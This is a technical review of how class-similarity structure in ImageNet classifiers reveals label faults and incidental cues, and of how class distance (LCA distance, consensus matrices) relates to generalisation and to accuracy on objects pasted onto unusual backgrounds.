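For the first step, WordNet gives a rough measure of how close two classes are in meaning. Filus and colleagues label each link in their similarity graphs with its depth in WordNet, which is low for distantly related classes, so a strong link between such classes stands out. In the 2017 Blocks study, Alsallakh and colleagues looked for repeated confusions outside the blocks on the diagonal. They hid every cell with fewer than ten mistakes; ten is a fifth of a class's 50 validation images.

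Filus and colleagues also have a rule for the second step. For an image $x$ of class $i$ with feature vector $h(x)$, they calculate

$$s(x) = \cos(h(x),\, w_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight vector of the other class. The image with the highest value supports the link most and the one with the lowest value supports it least. Taking both extremes from both classes gives four pictures per link. But each class has 500 training images, and one of them will be the best match even if the two classes have nothing in common. A random sample of each class helps to show whether the suspected cue is typical.

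Only the fourth step tests the hypothesis. Suppose husky is close to dogsled on a map, and the supporting images all show snow. The closeness could come from the snow or from the huskies pulling the sleds, and the map and images fit both explanations equally well. Photographs of huskies on grass would distinguish between them, because the dogsled score should fall if snow is the cause but hardly change if the dogs are.

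Bad labels are easier to confirm, because someone who knows the classes can usually see the fault at the second step.

### Overlapping classes

When Alsallakh and colleagues filtered the ImageNet confusions in this way, they found five kinds of fault in the choice of classes.

| Fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Two classes for the same thing | sunglass and sunglasses, missile and projectile |
| A kind and its subkind | mushroom and bolete, cup and coffee mug |
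| A whole and its part | airplane and wing, desktop computer and monitor |
| Very similar meanings | bookstore and library, gas mask and oxygen mask |
| An abstract class | groom, which overlaps with suit |

They estimate that these faults affect about 5% of the classes, or 50. If two classes contain the same kind of image, a classifier can only guess between them and will get about 50 of their 100 validation images wrong. If all 50 classes formed such pairs, this would cause 1,250 errors, or 2.5% of the validation set. Most of the overlaps are partial, so the real number is probably lower.

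The duplicate sunglasses class came from how the organisers collected images. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), WordNet defines "sunglass" as a convex lens for starting fires with the sun's rays. The organisers gathered candidate images from the web and paid online workers to confirm that each showed the named object. The workers saw the definition but no alternative labels, and the class filled with ordinary sunglasses.

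Kisel and colleagues also looked for overlaps more widely by clustering the classes on which a strong classifier had high error rates, then reviewing the clusters by hand. They found 151 problematic classes in 48 groups, about three times the Blocks estimate, partly because they included classes that mostly occur together, such as microphone and stage. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, correctly classified 73.5% of the validation images in the problematic classes and 86.6% in the others.

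The approach also works on faces. The celebrity classifier in the 2020 study rarely confused men with women, so Alsallakh and colleagues looked at the exceptions. Many were photographs that showed the celebrity's spouse. The team also found people who appeared under two identities, and twins who were hard to tell apart.

### Faults between classes that should be close

The procedure starts from surprising pairs, so it tends to miss faults between classes that people expect to be similar. For example, WordNet defines ImageNet's "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the images also include other tabby cats, South American wild cats and tigers. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images of three related classes.

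| Label | Predicted tiger | Predicted tiger cat | Predicted tabby cat | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger cat | 23.8% | 6.9% | 57.2% | 12.1% |
| tiger | 99.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| tabby cat | 0% | 8.5% | 76.4% | 15.1% |

OpenCLIP labels 23.8% of the "tiger cats" as tigers but never labels a tiger as a tiger cat. This one-way confusion is a better sign of bad labels than a link between the two classes on a map, which would look reasonable because both are cats. Kisel and colleagues take the 23.8% as an estimate of how many of the "tiger cats" really are tigers. As with flatfish and man, averaging the two directions would hide the difference between them.

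The labels are worse in the weasel family. An expert relabelled the validation images of four classes and found that the original labels were correct for 68% of the mink images, 44% of the weasels, 32% of the polecats and 2% (one of 50) of the black-footed ferrets. Of the images labelled black-footed ferret, 80% showed domestic ferrets. A map that placed black-footed ferret beside polecat and mink would look sensible despite these errors.

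Checking individual images can find some of these errors. Alsallakh and colleagues looked for images where the network gave its own answer a very high probability and the official label almost none. One image of a lion was labelled as a monkey. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also describe finding mislabelled images as one use of their tool.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often the images that models consistently misclassify have wrong labels. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels misclassified the same 1,892 validation images. Among those with a definite verdict from human annotators, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object in which no model named a class that was present. Among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, 28% had a wrong label, so more than a quarter of the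 apparent mistakes in an ordinary confusion matrix may come from images with bad labels.

Other reviews support this. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined by hand every remaining mistake of a few top models. According to Guo's summary, roughly half were not genuine mistakes. Peychev, Müller and colleagues later automated this kind of review in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*.

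A search based on failures still misses label errors that the classifier has learned. If the training set also calls domestic ferrets "black-footed ferrets", a network can learn to do the same, and its answer will count as correct. Results from Volkov and colleagues suggest that this happens. On 2,763 images whose single correct label differs from the original, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, gave the corrected answer 35.6% of the time. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, did so 46.1% of the time, although it was much less accurate overall. Some of this difference may arise because the annotators saw suggestions from other models that learned from images and text, which could have influenced the new labels.

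### What has been fixed

The new validation labels from Volkov and colleagues fix most of the known faults. The 12% of original labels that the team rejected belong to three groups of images: the 2,763 above, 1,387 with several correct labels that don't include the original, and 1,886 that show no ImageNet class. The annotators rewrote class definitions to match what the pictures show. For classes that mean the same thing, such as laptop and notebook, the scoring accepts either answer. An image of a keyboard can have both "computer keyboard" and "space bar" as labels.

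The new labels are public, but most researchers still use the ones from 2012. They also cover only the validation set, while a classifier learns its similarities from the training set. Researchers have relabelled training images automatically, and *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* (2026) adds an automated method for giving images several labels and two strategies for handling ambiguous class definitions. But relabelling doesn't change published classifiers already trained on the original labels, so a map of their weights can still show "sunglass" and "sunglasses" as near-duplicates.

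Even careful audits disagree about whether some labels are right. Guo found that the new labels and ReaL, an earlier relabelling of the same images, agree for 86% of images on whether the original label is right. ReaL rejects 15.7% of the original labels. Some contradictions can be found without judging what an image shows. Kisel and colleagues confirmed that 797 validation images have pixel-for-pixel copies in the training set under a different label. Removing these validation images raised the accuracy of one classifier, EfficientNetV2, from 85.6% to 86.5%.

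### Cues that remain guesses

Filus and colleagues used their graphs and supporting images to explain several odd links in networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They did not change any of the suspected cues. The last column of the table below lists changes that would test their explanations.

| Link | Proposed explanation | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| coral reef and rock beauty, a fish | The fish lives on reefs, so the two often appear together | Put the fish on a plain background |
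| coral reef and bolete, a mushroom | Both grow in clusters | Compare single boletes with groups |
| toucan and green mamba | Green markings, similar surroundings | Recolour the markings, then separately replace the background |
| robin and stage | Sky in the background, instruments that resemble branches | Replace the background, then separately remove the branches |

The reef example has the best support. The pictures that supported the link least were a reef photographed from a distance and a rock beauty out of the water. This fits the idea that the network links the fish with its surroundings, but pictures of fish out of the water also differ in lighting and pose. The toucan and robin links each have two proposed causes, and we can't tell from the pictures which one matters.

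The robin and stage classes may not be very similar, since the link between them comes from a spanning tree and could be weak. The similarity value and the number of other classes closer to the robin would help in deciding whether to look for a cue.

Other tools can help identify which cues to test. The LENS Project website shows the ten most important visual concepts that a ResNet-50 uses for each ImageNet class. For espresso, they include black coffee, foam and a handle, and the project describes the handle as a bias. Testing the model on photographs of espresso in cups without handles would show how much the handle affects its predictions.

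### Celebrities without their glasses

In the celebrity study, Alsallakh and colleagues went on to the fourth step. Their map suggested that the classifier relied on glasses for one group of people and on black-and-white photography for another. They collected photographs of the celebrities from outside the dataset that lacked the suspected feature, such as glasses wearers without their glasses. The scores "dropped significantly", and the classifier often misidentified the person.

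This is much better evidence than the map alone, but the paper doesn't report the size of the drop, the number of photographs or the error rate. It also doesn't describe a control. The new photographs came from outside the dataset, so they may also have differed in age, lighting or image quality. Outside photographs of the same people wearing their glasses would have shown how much of the drop was due to those differences.

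The test shows that the classifier had trouble recognising these people without glasses, but it leaves open whether glasses cause the similarity between them on the map. If they do, removing glasses from one person's picture should also lower the scores of the other glasses wearers, and adding glasses to someone who never wears them should raise those scores.

### Removing colour

In the Blocks study, Alsallakh and colleagues converted the ImageNet validation images to greyscale and classified them again with GoogLeNet. For each group of classes, they measured the change in precision, the share of images assigned to the group that really belong there.

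| Group | Change in greyscale |
|---|---|
| Dishes | −67% |
| Fruits | −60% |
| Vegetables | −43% |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3% |
| Measuring instruments | −1% |
| Electronic equipment | 0% |

The bottom rows act as a control, because performance on vehicles and electronics would also have dropped if greyscale pictures were too unusual for the network. The researchers found that the training images of such objects vary a lot in colour, so the network had to learn other features. The exceptions were objects with a particular colour in the training images, including lifeboats (−84%), tennis balls (−58%) and lipsticks (−42%). The network relied on colour even for objects with a distinctive shape.

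Whether relying on colour is a fault depends on the class. Colour is a reasonable way to recognise a lemon, but not a lipstick, which can be almost any colour. The test shows that the network uses colour, but a person has to judge whether that is appropriate for the class.

It also shows a limit of starting from a map. Lifeboats had the largest reported drop, but a cue that helps to recognise only one class doesn't bring that class closer to any other. Someone looking for suspiciously similar pairs would therefore have no reason to check the colour of lifeboats. Applying the same change to every class and comparing the results can find such cues.

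The team also rotated the images by 90 degrees, which lowered precision by 55% for vehicles and 50% for buildings, but by only 4% for invertebrates, whose training images showed them at many angles.

### A baseball beside a whale

One can also test a cue by adding it to an image. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did this with InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. An activation atlas is a map of the features inside a network. To make one, they ran a million images through the network, took the numbers that one layer computed at a random position in each image, and arranged the results on a plane with UMAP. They then divided the plane into cells, averaged the numbers in each cell, and generated a picture for each cell that would produce numbers close to its average.

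To compare two classes, they sorted the pictures by how much each set of features favours one class over the other. In the layer just before the logits, this is proportional to

$$h \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

where $h$ is the set of features and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the two class weight vectors. In the comparison of grey whale with great white shark, one of the pictures on the shark side looked like a baseball. The researchers suspected that the same feature responds to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top answer changed to great white shark. With a larger baseball, it changed to baseball.

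They found a similar overlap between steam locomotives and scuba divers' air tanks, which are both round, shiny and metallic. The atlas also suggested that noodles count more towards "wok" than "frying pan", but adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score less than the other patches had lowered the original scores in their pictures. The researchers had reason to expect a weaker effect, because the noodles had been nearer the middle of the comparison.

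They then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the class in question. The patches changed the answer to the intended class about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. As a control, they compared each patch with a patch of random noise, because any patch can change the answer by covering part of the object.

The researchers caution that many comparisons between classes don't lead to a working patch, and that they tested only one model. The success rate therefore applies to the patches they selected, and is weak evidence of how often a hypothesis drawn from an atlas is right. Adding a cue can show that it raises a class's score, but only removing it can show whether recognition depends on it. The baseball test shows that stitching can raise the shark score, but not that the network needs teeth to recognise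 a shark. In the glasses test, recognition suffered without the cue, which doesn't establish that glasses alone would raise anyone's score.

A class similarity map might never have revealed the link between baseball and great white shark. One shared feature adds little to the cosine between two weight vectors, and the two classes differ in most other ways.

### Building the groups into a network

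Alsallakh and colleagues also used class structure to improve AlexNet. Adding the group-sorting branches during training cut its top-5 error from 19.6% to 13.02%. Top-5 error is the share of images whose label is not among the five classes the network scores highest.

The researchers argue that the class hierarchy must be responsible for the whole gain, because the final network was no larger than the original. That rules out extra size as the explanation, but not the extra training signal from the branches. They credit that signal with fast early progress (top-5 error fell to 24.6% after four epochs) and suggest that having to satisfy several losses at once reduced overfitting. Both effects could occur even if the classes were grouped without regard to meaning.

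Besides random groups, a useful control would be to train the branches on the original 1,000 labels. The paper reports neither control and gives a single result for each network, with no repeated runs, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy.

The gain may also be smaller in newer networks. ResNets have shortcuts that carry the training signal to the early layers, so they have less need for extra branches. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues argue that the early layers of modern networks only extract simple features for later layers to use and don't separate classes themselves. If so, forcing those layers to sort images into groups could even interfere with that. They base this on inspecting the layers with their tool. Training a ResNet with and without the branches would test more directly whether the branches help.

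## Whether better class structure goes with better generalisation across models

Incidental cues such as snow can make unrelated classes look similar to a classifier. A classifier that depends less on such cues should have a more sensible class structure and perform better on images that lack them. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Jia Shi, Gautam Gare and colleagues compared 75 models to test whether a more sensible class structure goes with better generalisation.

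Their example is a model that learns to treat grass as a sign of an ostrich, which can happen because photographs often show ostriches on grass. Lions also appear on grass, so when this model gets an ostrich wrong, it may well label it a lion. A model that has learned to recognise ostriches by their long legs and neck is more likely to label it a crane. A drawing of an ostrich still has the legs and neck but may leave out the grass, so the second model should do better on drawings. Its mistakes on ordinary photographs should already hint at this.

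The argument assumes that classes close together in WordNet share the cues that transfer to new images, and that incidental cues link distant classes. This isn't always true. Most photographs of live fish show water, so a model that relies on blue water will often mistake one fish for another, and this counts as a mild mistake because fish are close together in WordNet.

### Measuring how bad a mistake is

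LCA stands for lowest common ancestor, the most specific WordNet entry that covers both the true class and the predicted one. If $y$ is the true class, $\hat y$ the predicted class and $N$ their lowest common ancestor, the LCA distance is

$$D(y, \hat y) = I(y) - I(N), \qquad I(\text{node}) = -\log_2 p(\text{node})$$

where $p$ is the share of all classes that lie under a node. For a single class out of 1,000, $p$ is 1/1,000. For an ancestor of $n$ classes it is $n$/1,000. The total cancels, so the distance is simply $\log_2 n$.

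In a tree with four classes, ostrich and crane might be grouped as birds, and lion and jaguar as cats. Mistaking an ostrich for a crane then has a distance of $\log_2 2 = 1$, and mistaking it for a lion has a distance of $\log_2 4 = 2$. A model's score is the average distance over the images it gets wrong, so the number it gets right doesn't affect the score. A model that makes ten mistakes of distance 1 and five of distance 2 scores 20/15, or about 1.33.

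On ImageNet, Shi and colleagues report 6.54 for a ResNet-50 and 6.33 for the version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50. These scores correspond to ancestors that cover about 93 and 80 classes respectively.

The measure is based on mistake severity, which Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues define in *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) as the height of the lowest common ancestor in the tree. They found that ImageNet networks made far fewer mistakes over the years, but that the severity of those mistakes hardly changed.

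Averaging distance over mistakes alone can make a worse model look better, as Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*. Suppose one model makes 10 mistakes on 100 images, each with a distance of 8. Another makes the same 10 mistakes and 10 more with a distance of 2. The second model is worse, but its average is 5 instead of 8. Averaging over all 100 images, with zero for a correct answer, ranks the models correctly, giving 0.8 for the first and 1.0 for the second. Karthik and colleagues found that two training methods meant to produce milder mistakes mostly added mild ones and left the severe ones in place.

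This matters for the comparison between ResNet-50 and CLIP. The ResNet-50 gets 26.7% of the ImageNet images wrong and this version of CLIP gets 42.1% wrong, so averaging LCA distance over all images gives 1.75 for the ResNet-50 and 2.66 for CLIP. CLIP's better LCA distance over mistakes alone could come from many additional mild mistakes. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) found that vision transformers trained only on ImageNet tend to make more high-severity mistakes than CLIP.

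The same reversal occurs in a simulation that Shi and colleagues use to illustrate their hypothesis. The simulation has four classes in two pairs. One model uses a feature that follows the pairs, and the other uses a feature that cuts across them.

| | Feature follows the tree | Feature cuts across the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar data | 32.9% | 14.2% |
| LCA distance, mistakes only | 1.005 | 2.000 |
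| LCA distance, all examples | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Errors on shifted data | 32.0% | 75.0% |

In the simulation, averaging over mistakes alone favours the model that does better on the shifted data, while averaging over all examples favours the other model. So the error-only average may be better for finding out which cues a model uses. But the researchers chose which feature would be missing from the shifted data, so the simulation doesn't test whether real incidental cues group classes differently from WordNet.

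### The test on 75 models

Of the 75 models, 36 are vision models trained on ImageNet's labels and 39 are vision-language models, such as CLIP, trained on images with text. Shi and colleagues measured each model's LCA distance and accuracy on ImageNet, then its accuracy on five shifted test sets. ImageNet-v2 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and places.

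Each cell below gives two correlations with accuracy on the shifted set, first for LCA distance and then for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The signs are omitted.

| Shifted test set | All 75 models | 36 vision models | 39 vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.582 / 0.980 | 0.988 / 0.998 | 0.978 / 0.998 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.903 / 0.275 | 0.893 / 0.908 | 0.921 / 0.927 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.883 / 0.140 | 0.877 / 0.895 | 0.931 / 0.923 |
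| ImageNet-A | 0.839 / 0.094 | 0.741 / 0.723 | 0.832 / 0.761 |
| ObjectNet | 0.956 / 0.522 | 0.953 / 0.949 | 0.968 / 0.972 |

Across all 75 models, LCA distance is a much better predictor than ImageNet accuracy on four of the five sets. A straight line fitted to LCA distance predicted ObjectNet accuracy with an average error of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 17.8 for a line fitted to ImageNet accuracy. On the same set, the two versions of *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), a method that uses how often pairs of models agree on the shifted images, had average errors of 13.1 and 26.5 points.

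Ordinary accuracy fails to predict generalisation in the pooled data because vision-language models do better on shifted images than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. The ResNet-50 scores 73.3% on ImageNet and 1.8% on ImageNet-A, while the ResNet-50 version of CLIP scores 57.9% and 21.8%. Some of the gap on ImageNet-A arises because its makers chose pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, which lowers the scores of models that resemble it.

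The exception, ImageNet-v2, is compatible with the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues suggest that its photographs are so similar to ImageNet's that even incidental cues work on them.

### Accuracy as the rival predictor

The results are very different in the columns for single families, where accuracy is the better predictor in six of the ten comparisons and LCA distance in four. The two differ by at most 0.02 except on ImageNet-A among vision-language models, where LCA distance leads by 0.07.

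Earlier work had shown that accuracy predicts generalisation well within a family of models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on shifted ones for thousands of models. They used a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range and turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, and the models fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-v2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. In experiments on CIFAR-10, changing the training time, the amount of training data or the model's settings moved models along the line but not off it.

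They also found exceptions. Models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new one. In one set of wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

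The vision and vision-language models also follow two separate lines, and LCA distance brings them together. Pooling two groups can create a correlation. If two groups of equal size show no relationship internally, but their averages lie four within-group standard deviations apart on both measures, the pooled correlation is 0.8. LCA distance does predict shifted accuracy within each family, so pooling doesn't explain the whole relationship. But its advantage over accuracy as a predictor comes almost entirely from the gap between the families, which is a single comparison however many models each family contains.

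Within a family of models, LCA distance adds little information beyond accuracy. Their correlation is 0.986 among the vision models and 0.969 among the vision-language models, but only 0.417 when the two families are pooled. This is consistent with Bertinetto and colleagues' finding that the severity of mistakes has barely changed, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. For example, going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raises accuracy from 69.8% to 73.3% but lowers LCA distance only from 6.64 to 6.54.

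A partial correlation estimates what LCA distance adds among models of equal accuracy. Let $L$ be LCA distance with its sign reversed, $A$ accuracy on ImageNet and $S$ accuracy on the shifted set:

$$r_{LS\cdot A} = \frac{r_{LS} - r_{LA}\,r_{AS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{LA}^2)(1-r_{AS}^2)}}$$

For vision-language models on ImageNet-A, this is (0.832 − 0.969 × 0.761) / 0.160, or 0.59. Across the four more strongly shifted sets, the published correlations give values from about 0.25 to 0.6 for vision-language models and from −0.1 to 0.3 for vision models. LCA distance therefore seems to add some information about the vision-language models, but little or none about the classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, whose maps researchers usually study.

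Even the result for vision-language models is weaker than it would be with 39 distinct models, because some of the 39 are near-copies of each other. The list includes OpenAI's ResNet-50 version of CLIP three times, once from OpenAI's release and twice from OpenCLIP's. It also includes, as separate models, five pairs of checkpoints saved one epoch apart in the same training run.

### What else separates the families

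Vision-language models also have larger and more varied training sets. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 models on nine qualities and found that larger training sets improve most of them. Vision-language models were strongly robust to changes such as a switch from photographs to sketches. Varied training data could improve accuracy on shifted images and make mistakes milder, without either effect causing the other.

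The text could also lower LCA distance directly. If CLIP's text network gives "ostrich" and "crane" similar vectors, the model's wrong answers will tend to be other birds, even if the image network responds partly to grass.

Comparing models already on the list could begin to separate these explanations. Some of the OpenCLIP models learned from 12 or 15 million captioned pictures and others from about two billion. If the models trained on less data also make mild mistakes but do poorly on shifted images, then training on captions explains the LCA distance and the amount of data explains the robustness.

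### Trees built from the models themselves

The result also holds without WordNet. Shi and colleagues built a tree from the class means of each of the 75 models. They divided the classes into 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 clusters, and took the distance between two classes from the finest level at which both were in the same cluster. They then used each tree to score the mistakes of all 75 models.

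| Shifted test set | WordNet | Average of 75 trees | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.582 | 0.815 | 0.721–0.863 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.715–0.829 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.883 | 0.712 | 0.646–0.780 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.662 | 0.577–0.717 |
| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.930 | 0.890–0.952 |

On ObjectNet, every tree worked nearly as well as WordNet, including those built from AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which are weak classifiers by current standards. The trees must therefore have much in common, such as the division between animals and artefacts. If so, a model's class structure is a poor guide to how that particular model will generalise. Its tree is mainly useful as another way to score any model's mistakes.

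The result also fits poorly with the ostrich hypothesis. If a model relies on grass, ostrich and lion should be close together in its tree, and mistaking one for the other should count as mild. Trees from such models should therefore be poor at separating mild mistakes from serious ones. On ObjectNet the models' trees are only slightly worse than WordNet, so most of the correlation there probably comes from broad groups that incidental cues don't affect. The larger drop on the other three strongly shifted sets is more consistent with the hypothesis. Repeating the calculation with randomly shuffled trees would show how much any tree contributes to the correlation.

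### Training with the tree

Shi and colleagues also tried changing the class structure with soft labels, which give a wrong class a higher target the closer it is to the correct class in WordNet. They froze six networks and trained a new last layer on each, using the soft labels alongside the ordinary loss. They then averaged this layer's weights with those of a conventionally trained one.

With ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 36.5% to 42.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet went from 79.5% to 79.8%. Only the treated model had averaged weights, which can improve accuracy on shifted images by themselves, but a supplementary experiment attributes the ImageNet-R gain to the soft labels. Accuracy there was 42.5% with soft labels alone and 36.6% with averaging alone.

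ResNet-50's six-point gain from soft labels was unusual, however. The other five networks gained only 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on ImageNet-R over their own averaged baselines.

It is less certain whether the gain depends on WordNet's content, because the researchers report no comparison with a shuffled tree or with ordinary label smoothing, which also gives every wrong class a target. Bertinetto and colleagues did shuffle the tree in similar experiments on photographs of plants and animals. In several settings, the shuffled tree gave a lower error rate than the real one, so a benefit from soft labels doesn't prove that the tree's meaning caused it.

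There is some evidence that the choice of tree matters. In a version of the experiment that allowed a small drop in ImageNet accuracy, Shi and colleagues gave ResNet-18 soft labels from different trees. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 32.4% with a tree built from its own features, 33.7% with one from OpenCLIP and 35.1% with WordNet. The conventionally trained layer scored 31.9%, or 32.7% with averaging. On this test set, the network's own tree added nothing beyond averaging, while WordNet supplied a grouping of the classes that the network's features did not already have.

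Soft labels can also make a model less accurate. Bertinetto and colleagues used them to train a ResNet-18 on 608 ImageNet classes. A strong setting lowered the average severity of mistakes from 6.97 to 6.62 but raised the error rate from 31.6% to 37.3%. A weaker setting changed neither by much.

For CLIP, one can add the tree to the prompt instead. Prompts that describe a dalmatian, for example, as a type of dog, which is a type of animal, raised accuracy from 39.4% to 43.1% on ObjectNet and from 58.9% to 62.6% on ImageNet. Both gains are 3.7 points, so clearer class descriptions explain them better than any special resistance to distribution shift does.

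### Newer predictors

More recent work also looks at how images spread within each class. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, treat the feature vectors of a class as a cloud of points. One of their measures, effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions of variation within the clouds that matter for separating the classes. Another, utility, falls towards zero when a network squeezes each cloud into a point, as in neural collapse. They expected networks with low values on these measures to have features too specialised for the classes they were trained on.

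To test this, the researchers used 20 ImageNet architectures, each with an older and a newer set of published weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. They trained a new last layer on each network for nine other tasks, such as recognising flowers, cars and aircraft. For the architectures where the two measures clearly favoured one set of weights, that set did better on the new tasks in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Across the architectures, the set with higher ImageNet accuracy did better only 37% of the time.

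Most of this success comes from the older weights transferring better. Always choosing the older set would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%), and the measures' seven additional successes all come from one architecture, WideResNet. The published results are therefore good evidence against choosing a model by ImageNet accuracy when the classes will change, but weaker evidence for choosing one by these two measures.

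The task also differs from the ostrich example, because the classes are new and the last layer is retrained. When Chou and colleagues kept the ten CIFAR-10 classes and corrupted the images with noise or blur, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. Broad similarity to human vision is not a good predictor either. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) found in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* that average agreement with human behaviour explained at most 7% of the variation in 118 models' resistance to adversarial attacks.

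Predictions are least reliable when incidental cues are strong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data, and reports that they fail on datasets where an attribute is closely associated with the class, such as grass with ostriches. When the researchers formed the groups from single categories, without such an association, five of the algorithms worked, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

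## Whether class distance predicts failures within a model

A user who knows which of two models handles new images better still doesn't know which of its answers to distrust. If a classifier has learned to associate ostriches with grass, it should do worse when an ostrich appears elsewhere, and perhaps worse still in a setting unrelated to birds. Bersch and colleagues used class distance to grade how unusual a background is for an object. Their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, consists of objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes, ranging from the most similar class to the least.

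Earlier tests were coarser. *Noise or Signal* (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and compared accuracy when objects were placed on backgrounds from their own class and from a random class. Networks trained only on backgrounds chose the right class 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, ordered backgrounds by how closely the things in them are associated with the object, whereas Bersch and colleagues derived their order from the classifiers.

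### Building the scale

They started with ten ImageNet classifiers, five vision transformers and five convolutional networks, and computed one minus the cosine between every two class weight vectors. Some classifiers spread their distances more widely than others and would dominate a plain average. So the researchers subtracted each classifier's mean distance and divided by its standard deviation before averaging:

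$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{d_{ij}^{(m)} - \bar d^{(m)}}{s^{(m)}}$$

Suppose husky and dogsled are 0.70 apart in a classifier where the mean distance between classes is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.10. In another classifier they are 0.96 apart, with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The pair scores −2 in both because its distance is two standard deviations below the mean. Finally, the researchers rescaled the averaged scores to run from 0 to 1. In this consensus matrix, hen is near other birds and holster is near weapons. The individual classifiers have similar broad groups but order the closest neighbours differently.

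The team made backgrounds from ImageNet validation photographs with outlined objects by removing the objects and filling the gaps with an image-editing network. A person supervised each removal and rejected poor results, leaving 1,137 empty scenes. The team also used the outlines to cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes.

Combining every object with every background would make 14 million pictures, so the main test used 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 kinds of scene. Each background was paired with up to four objects from every class, one object per picture, at random positions and in similar sizes. This made 953,862 pictures. A picture's distance is the rank of the pasted object's class among the neighbours of the background's original class. On a background that used to contain a husky, a wolf might have rank 1 and a lorry rank 800.

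### A steady fall in accuracy

Bersch and colleagues ran 35 models on these pictures, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and one version of CLIP. Accuracy fell with distance in every model. It was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the farthest 25 ranks than for the nearest 25, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

Pasting can leave visible edges or odd proportions, but these explain little of the drop. The team measured 18 properties of the pictures, such as the size and position of the object, and none had a correlation with distance above 0.027. Adding the contrast at the object's edge to the analysis also hardly changed the slope.

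The choice of objects matters more, because some cut-outs are hard to recognise on any background and these tend to have higher ranks. When the researchers allowed each object its own level of difficulty, the typical slope shrank by a third and the average drop went from 14.5 to 9.9 points. When they instead measured each object's difficulty by accuracy on plain backgrounds, the slope shrank by only 13%. Either way, every model's accuracy still fell. The controls cannot remove a mismatch specific to one pairing of object and background, such as a brightly lit object in a dim room.

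A drop of this size barely helps predict whether a model will get a given picture right. Before these adjustments, the typical slope was 0.93 points per 100 ranks. For a model that is right about half the time, this means the pictures it gets wrong are on average only about 31 ranks more distant than those it gets right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one has the greater distance about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

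### What the background adds

The team also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Six representative models were 12 to 16 points less accurate on cut-out objects against black, white or random noise than on the original photographs. On empty backgrounds, they averaged 13.3% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The models therefore rely mainly on the object, but they can sometimes identify the right class from the background alone.

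Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong guesses were among the 25 classes nearest to the one that had been removed. Shuffling the true classes among the backgrounds lowered this share to 2.9%, so the real share is 8.9 times what chance would produce. Other wrong guesses, such as "seashore" and "valley", described the scenery.

This suggests that classes close together in the consensus matrix tend to share surroundings as well as looks, like the reef fish and coral reef discussed earlier. Alternatively, the filled-in area may keep traces of the object that a network can detect but a person cannot. Filling an equally large area beside the object in other photographs would show what such traces contribute.

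### Backgrounds that reverse the trend

Accuracy falls with distance on average across backgrounds, but for some backgrounds it rises. For each of the 260 backgrounds, Bersch and colleagues sorted the pictures into 20 groups by distance and computed the rank correlation between distance and accuracy.

| Rank correlation | Backgrounds |
|---|---|
| −0.5 or below | 129 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 55 |
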